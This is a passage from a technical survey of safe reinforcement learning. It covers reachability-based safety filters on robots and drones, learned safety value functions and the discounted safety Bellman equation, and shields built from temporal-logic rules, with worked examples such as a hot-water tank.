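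Interventions also slow learning. The learning algorithm in these flights improves its controller by observing the results of that controller's own actions, so it learns little while the filter is in control. To reduce the number of interventions, Akametalu and colleagues added a penalty of $-c\log V(s)$ to the task, where $c$ is a small constant. The penalty rises steeply near the edge of the safe set, which encourages the learner to stay away from the edge. In a simulation of a cart that has to swing up a pole, the agent learned faster and the filter intervened less often. However, the designer has to modify the learning algorithm to add the penalty, which is unnecessary with the least-restrictive rule alone.

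The failure set was unusually easy to write because it needed only two altitudes, but Akametalu and colleagues still revised the lower limit. They first set it at 0.5 m and later lowered it to 0.2 m, the measured altitude of the vehicle's centre when its base touches the ground. The confidence check only tests predictions about forces, so it cannot detect anything missing from the failure set.

### Robust safety filters on real robots in 2025 and 2026

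For robots that work close to people, the failure set takes more knowledge to write. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built a filter for a robot arm that had learned its tasks from human demonstrations. In one task, where the robot and a person sorted blocks on the same table, any contact with the moving arm counted as a failure. In two others, contact was acceptable if the arm's kinetic energy stayed below a threshold for pain and injury:

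| Possible contact | Energy limit | Equivalent speed of a 1 kg mass |
|---|---|---|
| A hand that can move away | 0.265 J | 0.73 m/s |
| A hand that the robot could clamp | 0.014 J | 0.17 m/s |
| An eye, while feeding someone | 0.001 J | 0.04 m/s |

The filter computes every position that the arm and the person could reach in the next moments, given limits on how fast each can move. It lets the arm continue only if the arm could still brake safely along its planned path. Römer and colleagues recorded that the robot violated the limits 56% of the time on average without the filter and recorded no violations with it. Task success was about 80% in both cases. Most of the feeding tests used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, but the team also tried the filter with a person.

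Filters for walking robots involve too many variables for a grid, so they use neural networks to approximate $V$, as the next section explains. In *MAGICS* (2024), a four-legged robot with such a filter stayed upright for 25 seconds while a person tugged at it with forces that peaked above 120 N.

The least-restrictive rule can fail when $V$ is only approximate. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated four-legged robot subject to pushes of up to 50 N. The robot stayed safe in 38% of 50 trials, compared with 16% without a filter. Because the rule intervenes only at the last moment, it left no room for errors in the estimated boundary, and its rapid switching kept the robot from making much progress. A filter that limits how far $V$ can fall in a single step and changes the chosen action as little as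 possible kept the robot safe in all 50 trials.

Preventing failure may also prevent a robot from doing its task. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), largely the same team had a four-legged robot jump across a 25 cm gap. Failure meant that its trunk came too close to the ground, its body tilted too far or a part other than a foot hit something too hard. In 1,000 simulated attempts, a filter designed only to avoid failure kept the robot safe in 86%, but the robot crossed the gap in fewer than 1%, since it could avoid falling in by standing still. The team then also required that the robot still be able to cross and stay upright afterwards. With this filter, it crossed safely in 87% of attempts, and a real robot also made the jump. The theoretical guarantees apply to exact values of $V$, so they do not automatically cover the learned values.

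Disturbances can now be estimated much faster than in the 2017 flights. The drone in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) weighed 38 g and had to keep 1 m away from a fixed point while a fan blew on it. It learned the effect of the turbulence from the latest 10 seconds of data, without prior training, and became safer during the flight. *LBA-CBF* (2026) instead compares recent measurements with predictions for 250,000 candidate combinations of horizontal forces. This filter kept a small drone safe while a payload swung beneath it and continually changed the force.

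Many of these tests still depend on laboratory equipment. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports flights around nine obstacles with the filter running on board, but the drone flew in a netted space where motion capture measured its state 240 times a second. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) depends less on such equipment. Its small drone avoided obstacles using four laser range sensors, though a computer on the ground did the calculations. A wheeled robot in the same work did all its computing on board.

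Designers still have to decide how bad a disturbance the filter should withstand. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that this remains true when a neural network learns the opponent's strategy, because the designer sets the range of disturbances the opponent may use. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the planner for a four-legged robot assumed disturbances of at most 0.5 m/s. Before the final hardware trials, added disturbances and modelling errors together sometimes exceeded this limit, and the robot occasionally collided.

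Wrong assumptions about how others will move can be just as serious. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) tested a four-legged robot that had to avoid a small drone. In the model used for training, the drone kept a constant speed and heading, but in the tests it turned at random towards the robot. With a Hamilton-Jacobi filter, the robot hit the drone after one such turn, while a newer filter designed for uncertain systems avoided the collision.

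## Learning the unsafe region with a safety value function

The quadrotor's computer could solve for the safety function $V$ because the model had only two variables, altitude and vertical speed. A model of a humanoid robot has dozens, which is too many to solve for $V$ exactly. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy et al., 2019) showed how an agent can learn an approximation of $V$ from experience with a modified form of Q-learning. This works for much larger systems, but the approximation lacks the guarantees of the exact calculation.

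### Where the grid runs out

The exact method needs a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which rules it out for such robots. Some systems split into smaller parts that can be solved separately, but Ganai and colleagues note that such shortcuts still require a model of the dynamics and may not scale to the systems people control with learned policies.

Designers also have to compute most safe sets in advance. Shih, Meier and Rai point out in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that these sets become inaccurate if the real dynamics differ from the model.

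Q-learning with a neural network needs neither a grid nor a model. However, ordinary Q-learning adds up rewards over time, whereas safety depends on the lowest margin the agent will ever reach.

### The safety Bellman equation

Without disturbances, the quadrotor's Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition becomes, in discrete time steps,

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $g$ is the margin function and $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The 2008 gas turbine method took a minimum over rewards in the same way.

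The true $V$ satisfies this equation, but so do many wrong answers. Suppose a car is parked 1 m from a wall and stays there. Its margin is 1, and the equation becomes $V=\min\{1,V\}$. The correct value is 1, but 0 and −5 also satisfy the equation, so a learner that starts with an estimate of −5 will never correct it.

The update is not a contraction. A contraction always brings two different estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any starting point. The discount factor makes the ordinary Q-learning update a contraction. Under the safety equation, estimates of 1 and −5 for the parked car stay 6 apart however often the learner updates them.

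Fisac and colleagues restored contraction by mixing in the current margin:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, one update moves the parked car's estimate from −5 to −4.4, which reduces the error by 10%. Further updates bring the estimate closer to 1. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, the episode ends immediately and the current margin is the final result.

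An agent can learn the Q-function version from recorded transitions. For each one, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Learning the safety value function requires only the margin, the action and the next state. The learned function, called a safety critic, estimates how close to failure an action will eventually bring the agent.

### How discounting moves the boundary

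The discounted equation has a unique solution, but that solution can misplace the boundary of the safe set. For example, an agent with no choice of action moves in order through three states with margins 3, 1 and −1, and stays in the third. Every path ends in failure, so the true value of all three states is −1.

| State | Margin | True value | Value at $\gamma=0.9$ | Value at $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
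| First | 3 | −1 | −0.42 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, the value of the second state is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-1)=-0.8$, and that of the first is $0.1\times3+0.9\times(-0.8)=-0.42$. Both signs are correct. At $\gamma=0.5$, the values are 0 and 1.5 respectively, and since 0 counts as safe, the learner labels both doomed states safe. The first state gets the right label only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.82.

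These errors can make the exact solution label unsafe states safe, but never the reverse. Ending an episode early can hide a low margin that would have come later, but it cannot create one, so the discounted value is never lower than the true value.

The size of the error depends on how long failure takes and on the units of the margin. The car from the first section, travelling at 20 m/s and 39 m from the wall, hits the wall on the 34th step even with full braking. If the margin is the distance to the wall in metres, and −1 after a collision, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the car has a value of about +4, which wrongly counts as safe. With $\gamma=0.999$, the value is about −0.45, which correctly counts as unsafe.

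The designer could instead keep $\gamma=0.99$ and set the margin after a collision to −10, which would give a value of about −2.4 without changing the failure set. The exact safe set depends only on whether the margin is negative, but the discounted one also depends on how negative it is. Designers who choose a margin scale for convenience can therefore move the safety boundary unintentionally. Failure penalties have a similar weakness, since a penalty that deters a failure that happens soon may be too small to deter one that happens later.

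### Systems with up to 18 variables

Fisac and colleagues first validated their formulation by comparing the safety results from Q-learning with analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Some of these experiments used policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

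The 18-variable result shows that the method can run on systems far too large for a grid. It is weaker evidence that the learned boundary is right, because an exact solution can't be computed at that size for comparison. The survey by Ganai and colleagues classifies the 2019 method as deterministic, so the method lacks the protection against disturbances that the quadrotor had. The survey also lists later learned methods that handle up to 112 state variables, based on lidar readings, and others that use camera images.

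### Reaching a goal without failing

A robot can often stay safe by standing still. Hsu and colleagues therefore extended the method to reach-avoid problems, in which the agent must reach a target without entering the failure set on the way. They add a second margin $\ell(s)$, which is non-negative inside the target and negative outside it. In this report's sign convention, their equation is

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

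The value is non-negative exactly when the agent can reach the target without failing first. The equation does not cover what happens after the agent reaches the target, so a designer who needs lasting safety must choose a target where the agent can stay safe.

This equation is not a contraction either, so Hsu and colleagues again add a discount. They set $V(s)$ to a weighted average, with weight $\gamma$ on the original right-hand side and weight $1-\gamma$ on $\min\{\ell(s),g(s)\}$. The resulting error is in the opposite direction from the one in the safety problem, where an episode that ends early counts as a success if the agent has not failed yet. In the reach-avoid problem, it counts as a failure if the agent has not reached the target yet. They prove that the discounted solution never labels a state successful when it is not, and that under mild conditions the error disappears as $\gamma$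 approaches 1.

They compared the reach-avoid method with an ordinary sum of costs on a simple task. A particle moves upwards at a constant speed and can steer only left or right past three obstacles to a target. The ordinary method gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for failing. It did well with a penalty of 1, though its paths often passed close to obstacles, and learned much more slowly with a penalty of 0.1. The reach-avoid method needed no penalty. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, the ordinary method failed to steer around them from the central region, while the reach-avoid method got nearly every starting position right.

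The networks made more mistakes on harder problems. Hsu and colleagues compared each prediction with the outcome of running the learned policy from the same state. A false success is a state from which the network predicted success but the policy failed, and a false failure is the opposite. The first two rows below are for a car that drives at constant speed and must reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one.

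| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| One car trying to get past another | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

False successes are the dangerous errors. The theorem rules them out for the exact solution of the discounted equation, but a neural network only approximates that solution.

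In the last row, the defending car acts as the worst-case disturbance, but its strategy was also learned, so it may be weaker than the true worst case. Hsu and colleagues tested it by trying $3^{10}$ (59,049) fixed sequences of manoeuvres for the defender. In 33% of the sampled states where the attacker had beaten the learned defender, at least one sequence stopped the attacker. A learned value function can therefore make a state look safe because the learned opponent is too weak. In the states where the attacker had lost, the same check found errors in only 1.2%.

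Their remedy is to check safety in simulation instead of trusting the network. Before the agent takes an action, a simulator checks whether the learned policy could still reach the target safely afterwards. If it could, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the learned policy takes over. For the two cars in the first rows of the table, this reduced false successes to zero and left false failures at 4.8% and 2.5%. False successes are zero by design, because the filter accepts only states from which the simulation succeeded. The filter needs a simulator that is accurate and fast enough to use while the system is running, so the designer again needs a good model.

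### Learning a yes-or-no answer

One repair is to drop the discount and accept that the equation has several solutions. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, do this by replacing the margin with a binary label, 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. An action is unsafe if the current state is a failure or if every action in the next state is unsafe:

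$$b(s,a)=\max\Big\{i(s),\ \min_{a'}b(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Here $i(s)$ is the failure label, and $b(s,a)=1$ means that the action is unsafe.

One solution to this equation labels every state unsafe, which is useless. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution identifies a region in which the agent can stay safe forever. The agent cannot enter that region from outside it. A solution may leave out part of the true safe set, such as a second region that the agent cannot reach from the first, but it never includes a state from which failure is unavoidable.

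To avoid the useless solution, the designer supplies some state-action pairs that are known to be safe. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. A neural network learns to label the known examples safe.
2. The agent runs ten episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network considers safe.
3. The algorithm uses the equation to work out which of the recorded actions are unsafe.
4. The network trains on both sets of examples until it labels all of them correctly. The algorithm then recomputes the unsafe labels and retrains the network if any have changed.
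5. The agent collects more episodes, and the process repeats.

The test was a pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal, with two state variables and five possible torques. The known safe examples came from a small region around the upright position. Over five runs, the method had far fewer failures during training than the 2019 method with $\gamma=0.9999$. After training, its policies were safe in all or nearly all episodes. The 2019 method was fully safe only if the agent rejected every action valued below a sufficiently high positive threshold, which left fewer actions to explore.

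This supports the claim that discounting makes a safety critic harder to use, but only on a problem small enough to solve on a grid. The training episodes also started in states from the safe region that Castellano and colleagues had computed numerically, which a designer who needs to learn the region would not know. The theorem covers exact solutions, while the algorithm checks the equation only at the states in its data.

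### Discounts that preserve the sign

Two methods from 2026 keep the discount but apply it so that it cannot change a value's sign. In *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) object that the 2019 method adds its discount ad hoc instead of deriving it from an objective for the whole trajectory. They assign a negative number to states inside the failure set and zero to all others, and take an ordinary discounted sum of these numbers. A state's value is then negative if the agent cannot avoid failure from that state, and zero if it can.

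In the three-state example, suppose the failure state contributes −1 at every step. The first state then has a value of −8.1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and −0.5 at $\gamma=0.5$, so both values correctly mark it as unsafe. This is the same as a failure penalty with no task reward to offset it, so even a small penalty is enough.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the minimum and discount the future margin instead. For a problem where the agent must avoid failure, their equation is, in simplified form,

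$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \gamma\max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

The first state in the example now has a value of −0.81 at $\gamma=0.9$ and −0.25 at $\gamma=0.5$. Multiplying a negative number by $\gamma$ brings it closer to zero but never makes it positive.

Both methods lose information about how safe a safe state is. For the parked car, the second equation becomes $V=\min\{1,\gamma V\}$, and its only solution is 0. A car parked 100 m from the wall also gets 0. Unsafe states can have values close to 0 too. At $\gamma=0.9$, a state 50 steps before a failure with margin −1 has a value of about −0.005, so a network error of 0.01 could make it look safe. The exact value has the correct sign for any $\gamma$, but a neural network may have trouble learning that sign when $\gamma$ is low or failure is far off.

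The tests so far used small systems. Solanki and colleagues compared their learned values with a numerical solution on a classical benchmark. El-Hajj and colleagues tested a mass that the controller pushes back and forth and a car that must avoid a circular area. The controller can eventually bring the mass to its target from any state, so that problem has no boundary to check. For the car, which has three state variables, the learned boundary agreed well with the numerical one. Training also used a known model to simulate the result of each action. These results confirm the theory where an exact answer is available, but don't show whether the method would outperform the 2019 version on a large robot.

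### Looking more than one step ahead

On large robots, one-step updates may be a bigger problem than discounting. Each update in the 2019 method uses only the next step, so information about a fall spreads back one step at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by taking the lowest margin over several recorded steps at once.

The algorithm draws the number of steps $n$ from a geometric distribution with an average of $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 100 steps when $\lambda=0.99$ and 2 when $\lambda=0.5$. At the end of those steps, it includes the network's estimate with probability $\delta^n$ and otherwise ignores it. Any $\delta$ below 1 makes the update a contraction. The solution approaches the true lowest margin as $\lambda$ approaches 1, so the designer can raise $\lambda$ to improve accuracy without losing contraction. In the 2019 method, a single number, $\gamma$,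 controls both accuracy and contraction.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They trained a walking policy, then disturbed the robot and trained a network to predict when that policy would fail. Failure meant losing balance or, in one task, being hit by a ball. For the real-robot tests, they pushed the robot or threw balls at it and applied the network trained in simulation to the recordings. The table compares the one-step 2019 method with the new one at $\lambda=0.99$. "Missed" is the share of states leading to failure that the method labelled safe. "Warning" is the share of the available warning time that the method used.

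| Task | One-step: missed | New: missed | One-step: warning | New: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49% | 0.2% | 22% | almost 100% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 60% | 6% | 22% | 98% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 60% | 6% | 23% | 99% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 45% | 20% | 62% | 81% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72% | 31% | 14% | 74% |

With $\lambda=0$, the new method looks only one step ahead, like the 2019 method, but has almost no discounting. It missed 47% of the doomed states on simulated flat ground, about as many as the 2019 method did. This suggests that slow learning from single steps, rather than the discount, caused most of the errors. However, training lasted only 2,000 update steps, and the one-step method might have caught up with more training.

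Every method did worse on the real robot. A network trained directly on the eventual outcome of each episode still missed 20% of the doomed states on flat ground and 23% with thrown balls. On flat ground, the new method missed the fewest with $\lambda=0.5$. Chen and colleagues suggest that long look-ahead works less well when noisy sensors make the robot's future hard to predict. Longer look-ahead remained better with thrown balls, which followed smooth paths that a motion-capture system could track.

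These networks are also narrower than the original $V$, because they predict only whether one particular walking policy will fail. A state belongs to the unsafe set only if every policy fails from it, so a robot that this policy cannot save might recover with another one. The method can warn of a fall, but it does not provide the action that would prevent it.

### Learning safety and the task together

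Rao and colleagues build the 2019 equation into the task's value function. Their agent learns one function that estimates the safety value of its current policy, including under the worst disturbance, and another that estimates the task reward. At each update, the safety value caps the task value, so a large reward cannot make up for a low safety margin. The agent therefore needs no separate filter to correct its actions.

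The ceiling makes sense only if both quantities are in comparable units, so the designer must scale the margin to match the task reward. The two functions also depend on each other. A small change in the task value can switch the agent to a different action, which can abruptly change the safety value. Each update is a contraction while the other function stays fixed, but Rao and colleagues do not show that the combined update is a contraction. They therefore let the safety value learn faster than the task value and prove convergence for finite sets of states and actions. Tests with neural networks on simulated control tasks had "near-zero safety violations" after training, whereas the theory's guarantee is safety at all times.

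### What the agent must still be told

A neural network trained on the safety Bellman equation lacks a proof like the one for the quadrotor's safe set. Contraction guarantees that the updates converge when the agent keeps a separate value for each state and action and tries all of them indefinitely. But a network has to fit its values to a limited sample of states, and El-Hajj and colleagues point out that this step can destroy the contraction. It is an open question whether their own method converges with a neural network.

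The 2019 method also needs a margin for every state the agent visits. In the pendulum test, Castellano and colleagues used the angle remaining before the pendulum reached the horizontal. The designer must be able to recognise the failure set and measure the margin to it. The method then finds the rest of the unsafe set, the states from which failure is unavoidable. The objection that it assumes someone already knows all the unsafe states is therefore correct only for the failure set.

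The margin is easy to measure for a pendulum or a simulated humanoid, where a program can read every angle and distance, but harder for a robot that might spill a drink or frighten a child. The binary version needs only a signal that a failure has happened, but it gives the agent no warning as it approaches one. Even with a good margin function, training with the 2019 method may itself be unsafe, as Solanki and colleagues note. The agent begins with an untrained safety critic and corrects it partly by failing, which is why the networks in the experiments described here were trained in simulation.

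## Shields built from logical rules

A learned safety critic usually needs many failures as training data, and its remaining errors are hard to rule out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, avoid both problems by having the designer specify in a formal logic what must never happen and supply a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm uses both to compute a shield before the agent first acts. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation and allows all others.

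### Rules that need a memory

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the inflow valve is open. The agent opens and closes the valve and has to learn which water levels save the most energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

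The limits on the water level define an ordinary failure set, but the valve rule does not. Suppose the tank contains 50 litres and the valve is open. Closing the valve breaks the rule if it opened one second ago, but not if it opened ten seconds ago. The level and the valve position are the same in both cases, so no set of levels and positions can capture the rule. The designer has to add memory to the state, such as the number of seconds left before the valve may move again. The forbidden situations then form a set of states again.

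Alshiekh and colleagues express such rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The operator $G$ means "always", and $X$ means "at the next step". With steps of one second, half of the valve rule is

$$G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{closed})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{closed}\wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big).$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. Swapping "open" and "closed" gives the other half.

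The method accepts only safety specifications, which are rules whose violations can always be confirmed after a finite number of steps. For example, it accepts "the tank must never overflow" but not "the tank must eventually be full", because an empty tank could always fill up later.

### From the rules to a list of allowed actions

The algorithm treats safety as a game, the discrete counterpart of the one that produced the quadrotor's safe set:

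1. It translates the rules into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that follows events and enters an error state at the first violation. The valve rule needs six ordinary states: open or closed, with zero, one or two more seconds to wait.
2. The designer supplies an abstraction, a second automaton that lists everything the environment might do. In whole litres, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 each second while the valve is open, and falls by 0 or 1 while it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities.
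3. The algorithm combines the two automata into a game. The agent chooses the valve setting, and an imaginary opponent chooses any change in level that the abstraction permits.
4. It computes the winning region, the states from which the agent can avoid the error state for ever. It starts with all error-free states and removes each one where every action might lead to an error or to a state it has already removed. It repeats this until nothing changes.
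5. In every remaining state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to keep the system in the winning region.

For the tank, this calculation can be done by hand. If the level is 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second, the level could reach 100, so the algorithm removes this state. It then removes 96 litres with two seconds to wait, because that state could lead to the one just removed. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to 96 litres with two seconds to wait, so the shield forbids it. Opening it at 93 litres is safe, because three seconds of inflow bring the level to 99 at most.

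In the other direction, a valve that has just closed may let the tank lose 3 litres before it can reopen, so closing it requires at least 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds, 93 and 4. The full set of choices, once the valve has waited long enough, is:

| Level (litres) | If the valve is closed | If the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must open | Must stay open |
| 2–3 | May do either | Must stay open |
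| 4–93 | May do either | May do either |
| 94–97 | Must stay closed | May do either |
| 98–99 | Must stay closed | Must close |

A rule that checked only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres. The tank could then overflow in the second after that, before the valve rule allowed the agent to close the valve.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a trained policy that was not designed to use one.

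When a shield overrules an agent's choice, the training method has to settle what the agent learns from it. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the reward that the replacement earned. If the rejected action is credited, the agent may keep choosing unsafe actions because it isn't penalized for them. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions either, so with either option the shield has to stay in place after training.

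An agent can also submit several ranked actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If the first two are unsafe and the third is safe, the agent can learn about all three in a single step.

Both arrangements preserve the convergence guarantees of ordinary learning algorithms, provided the agent can observe the shield's memory as well as the environment. If an agent at 50 litres could not observe the valve's waiting time, the same command would sometimes work and sometimes fail for no apparent reason.

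### Four tests and the cost of checking

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four environments. They plotted the reward per episode but did not list the number of violations.

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls. In one of them it could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, and in the other it had to avoid a moving opponent. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards. In the bomb world, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions did not reach the maximum reward. In the other, only a robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path.
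- A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block. The unshielded car, a DQN, was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster.
- In Seaquest, the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and could not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield prevented violations of both rules without changing the agent's performance.
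- In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

Each shield with a reported computing time took 2 seconds or less to compute. The shields were small enough for this because they ignored most of the environment. The car's shield, for example, took as input only which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, so it needed about 23 pixels to turn away from a wall ahead, well under the 60 available.

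The lack of violations is weak evidence because the proof guarantees it when the abstraction is correct, and the grid-world abstraction was exact. The faster learning is more informative because no theorem guaranteed it. The choice of rules also matters. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life in Seaquest as a catastrophe, but these rules do not cover collisions with enemies, so a shielded submarine can obey both rules and still lose the game.

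A shield can be slow to run even if it is quick to compute. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained agents to steer a particle around obstacles. Their five best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet a formal check found situations in which each one would act unsafely. A shield prevented these unsafe actions but made an episode 31 to 40 times slower to compute, although it replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions. They then switched it on only where they could not prove the policy safe, which reduced the slowdown to a factor of 13 to 22. The proofs took about two hours per policy. Their shield used 1,000 formulas, so a simpler one would add less delay.

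### What the abstraction leaves out

The guarantee holds only if the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. Any other behavior counts as a win for the agent in the game, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

If a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second instead of 2, the shield still allows the agent to open it at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could hold 102. The correct limit would be 90. As with the quadrotor's disturbance bound, assuming a wider range of behaviour guards against such errors but makes the shield more restrictive.

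Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without a model there is no way to know which actions are safe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, say shields are not commonly used partly because software is missing and partly because modelling requires expertise. Their library generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds, but it examines every state individually and so handles only small problems.

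Shields can also use probabilities. The risk of an action is the chance of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows any action whose risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. On a slippery path beside lava, agents with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times, while an unshielded agent kept falling in.

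Like the threshold for early aborts in Leave No Trace, $\delta$ limits the risk of each action but not the total. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run. The expected budget after each step cannot exceed the current one. For example, an agent with a budget of 5% may take an action that leads to two states with equal probability, and carry 10% into one and 0% into the other, provided it can keep its risk within the budget for each state.

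A shield can also be built without knowing the probabilities in advance. A simulator supplies samples of every action in every state, and the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each probability. It then builds a cautious shield using the worst values within these intervals. In three simulated environments, shields that used simple estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were scarce. The cautious shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward until more data was available. With too few samples, the algorithm could not build a cautious shield.

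Sampling can't prove that an event is impossible, however. If the tank never overflows in 1,000 trials of an action, a 95% interval for the probability of an overflow still reaches about 0.37%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. The absolute guarantee still depends on a part of the abstraction that the designer has to supply.

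### ShieldPPO and mistakes that happen only once

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) presents ShieldPPO, an algorithm meant to keep an agent from repeating a catastrophe, though not to prevent the first one. It adds a table of catastrophic state-action pairs to PPO, a standard learning algorithm. When an action turns out to be catastrophic, ShieldPPO records the state and action in the table and blocks that action in that state from then on. Other agents can use the same table, so a fleet of cars could avoid a mistake that one of them has already made.

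Building a shield by storing past mistakes requires a discrete environment and few enough mistakes to store. It also requires feedback that identifies the action responsible, which is often not the last one before the crash. For example, in a corridor of states $s_1,s_2,\dots,s_n$ where every action leads one step further and $s_n$ is a catastrophe, the whole corridor belongs to the unsafe set, so the mistake was entering $s_1$. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that a simulator or accident investigators could identify this mistake, but in their experiments the environment reports it, so the feedback supplies the boundary of the unsafe set one point at a time.

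ShieldPPO was tested in a grid where lava sometimes covered some of the tiles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. It could not see the lava but received a code for the current arrangement. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. It was also the only algorithm to settle reliably on the best policy. One algorithm designed to avoid risk made fewer mistakes overall, but only because it learned to stand almost still. Ten agents sharing a table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

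The promise not to repeat mistakes offers less protection in a varied world. The grid has about $2\times10^{25}$ possible lava arrangements, and an agent that steps into lava on one tile learns nothing about the next, so it could keep making new mistakes indefinitely. Shperberg and colleagues propose combining the table with a neural network that generalises, although such a network could also block safe actions.

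### Rules that change as a robot moves

A robot in unknown terrain discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one changes the safety rules its shield must enforce. Computing a new shield every time is slow, and preparing one for every arrangement of obstacles is impossible. A field of view of 400 squares, for example, has $2^{400}$ arrangements. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) instead compute 400 small shields in advance, each for an obstacle in one square. At run time, they combine the shields for the squares that contain obstacles.

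The combined shield allows only actions that all the relevant shields allow. This can create dead ends, for example where one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The algorithm removes these dead ends and any states from which the robot could no longer avoid them. Because the robot can't see past the edge of the visible area, it treats that edge as a wall. If the new shield does not cover the robot's current position, the robot keeps the old one until a later shield does. This is safe as long as the obstacles don't move.

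In simulation, preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how finely the model divided space. Across 70 random navigation problems at each resolution, updating the shields was up to five times faster than computing new ones. An update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while the robot's model assumed a new decision every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would have to move more slowly or use a faster computer. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck.

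### Repairing the rules

If an assumption about the environment turns out to be false, the shield may have no action that satisfies all its rules. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks one of the two rules.

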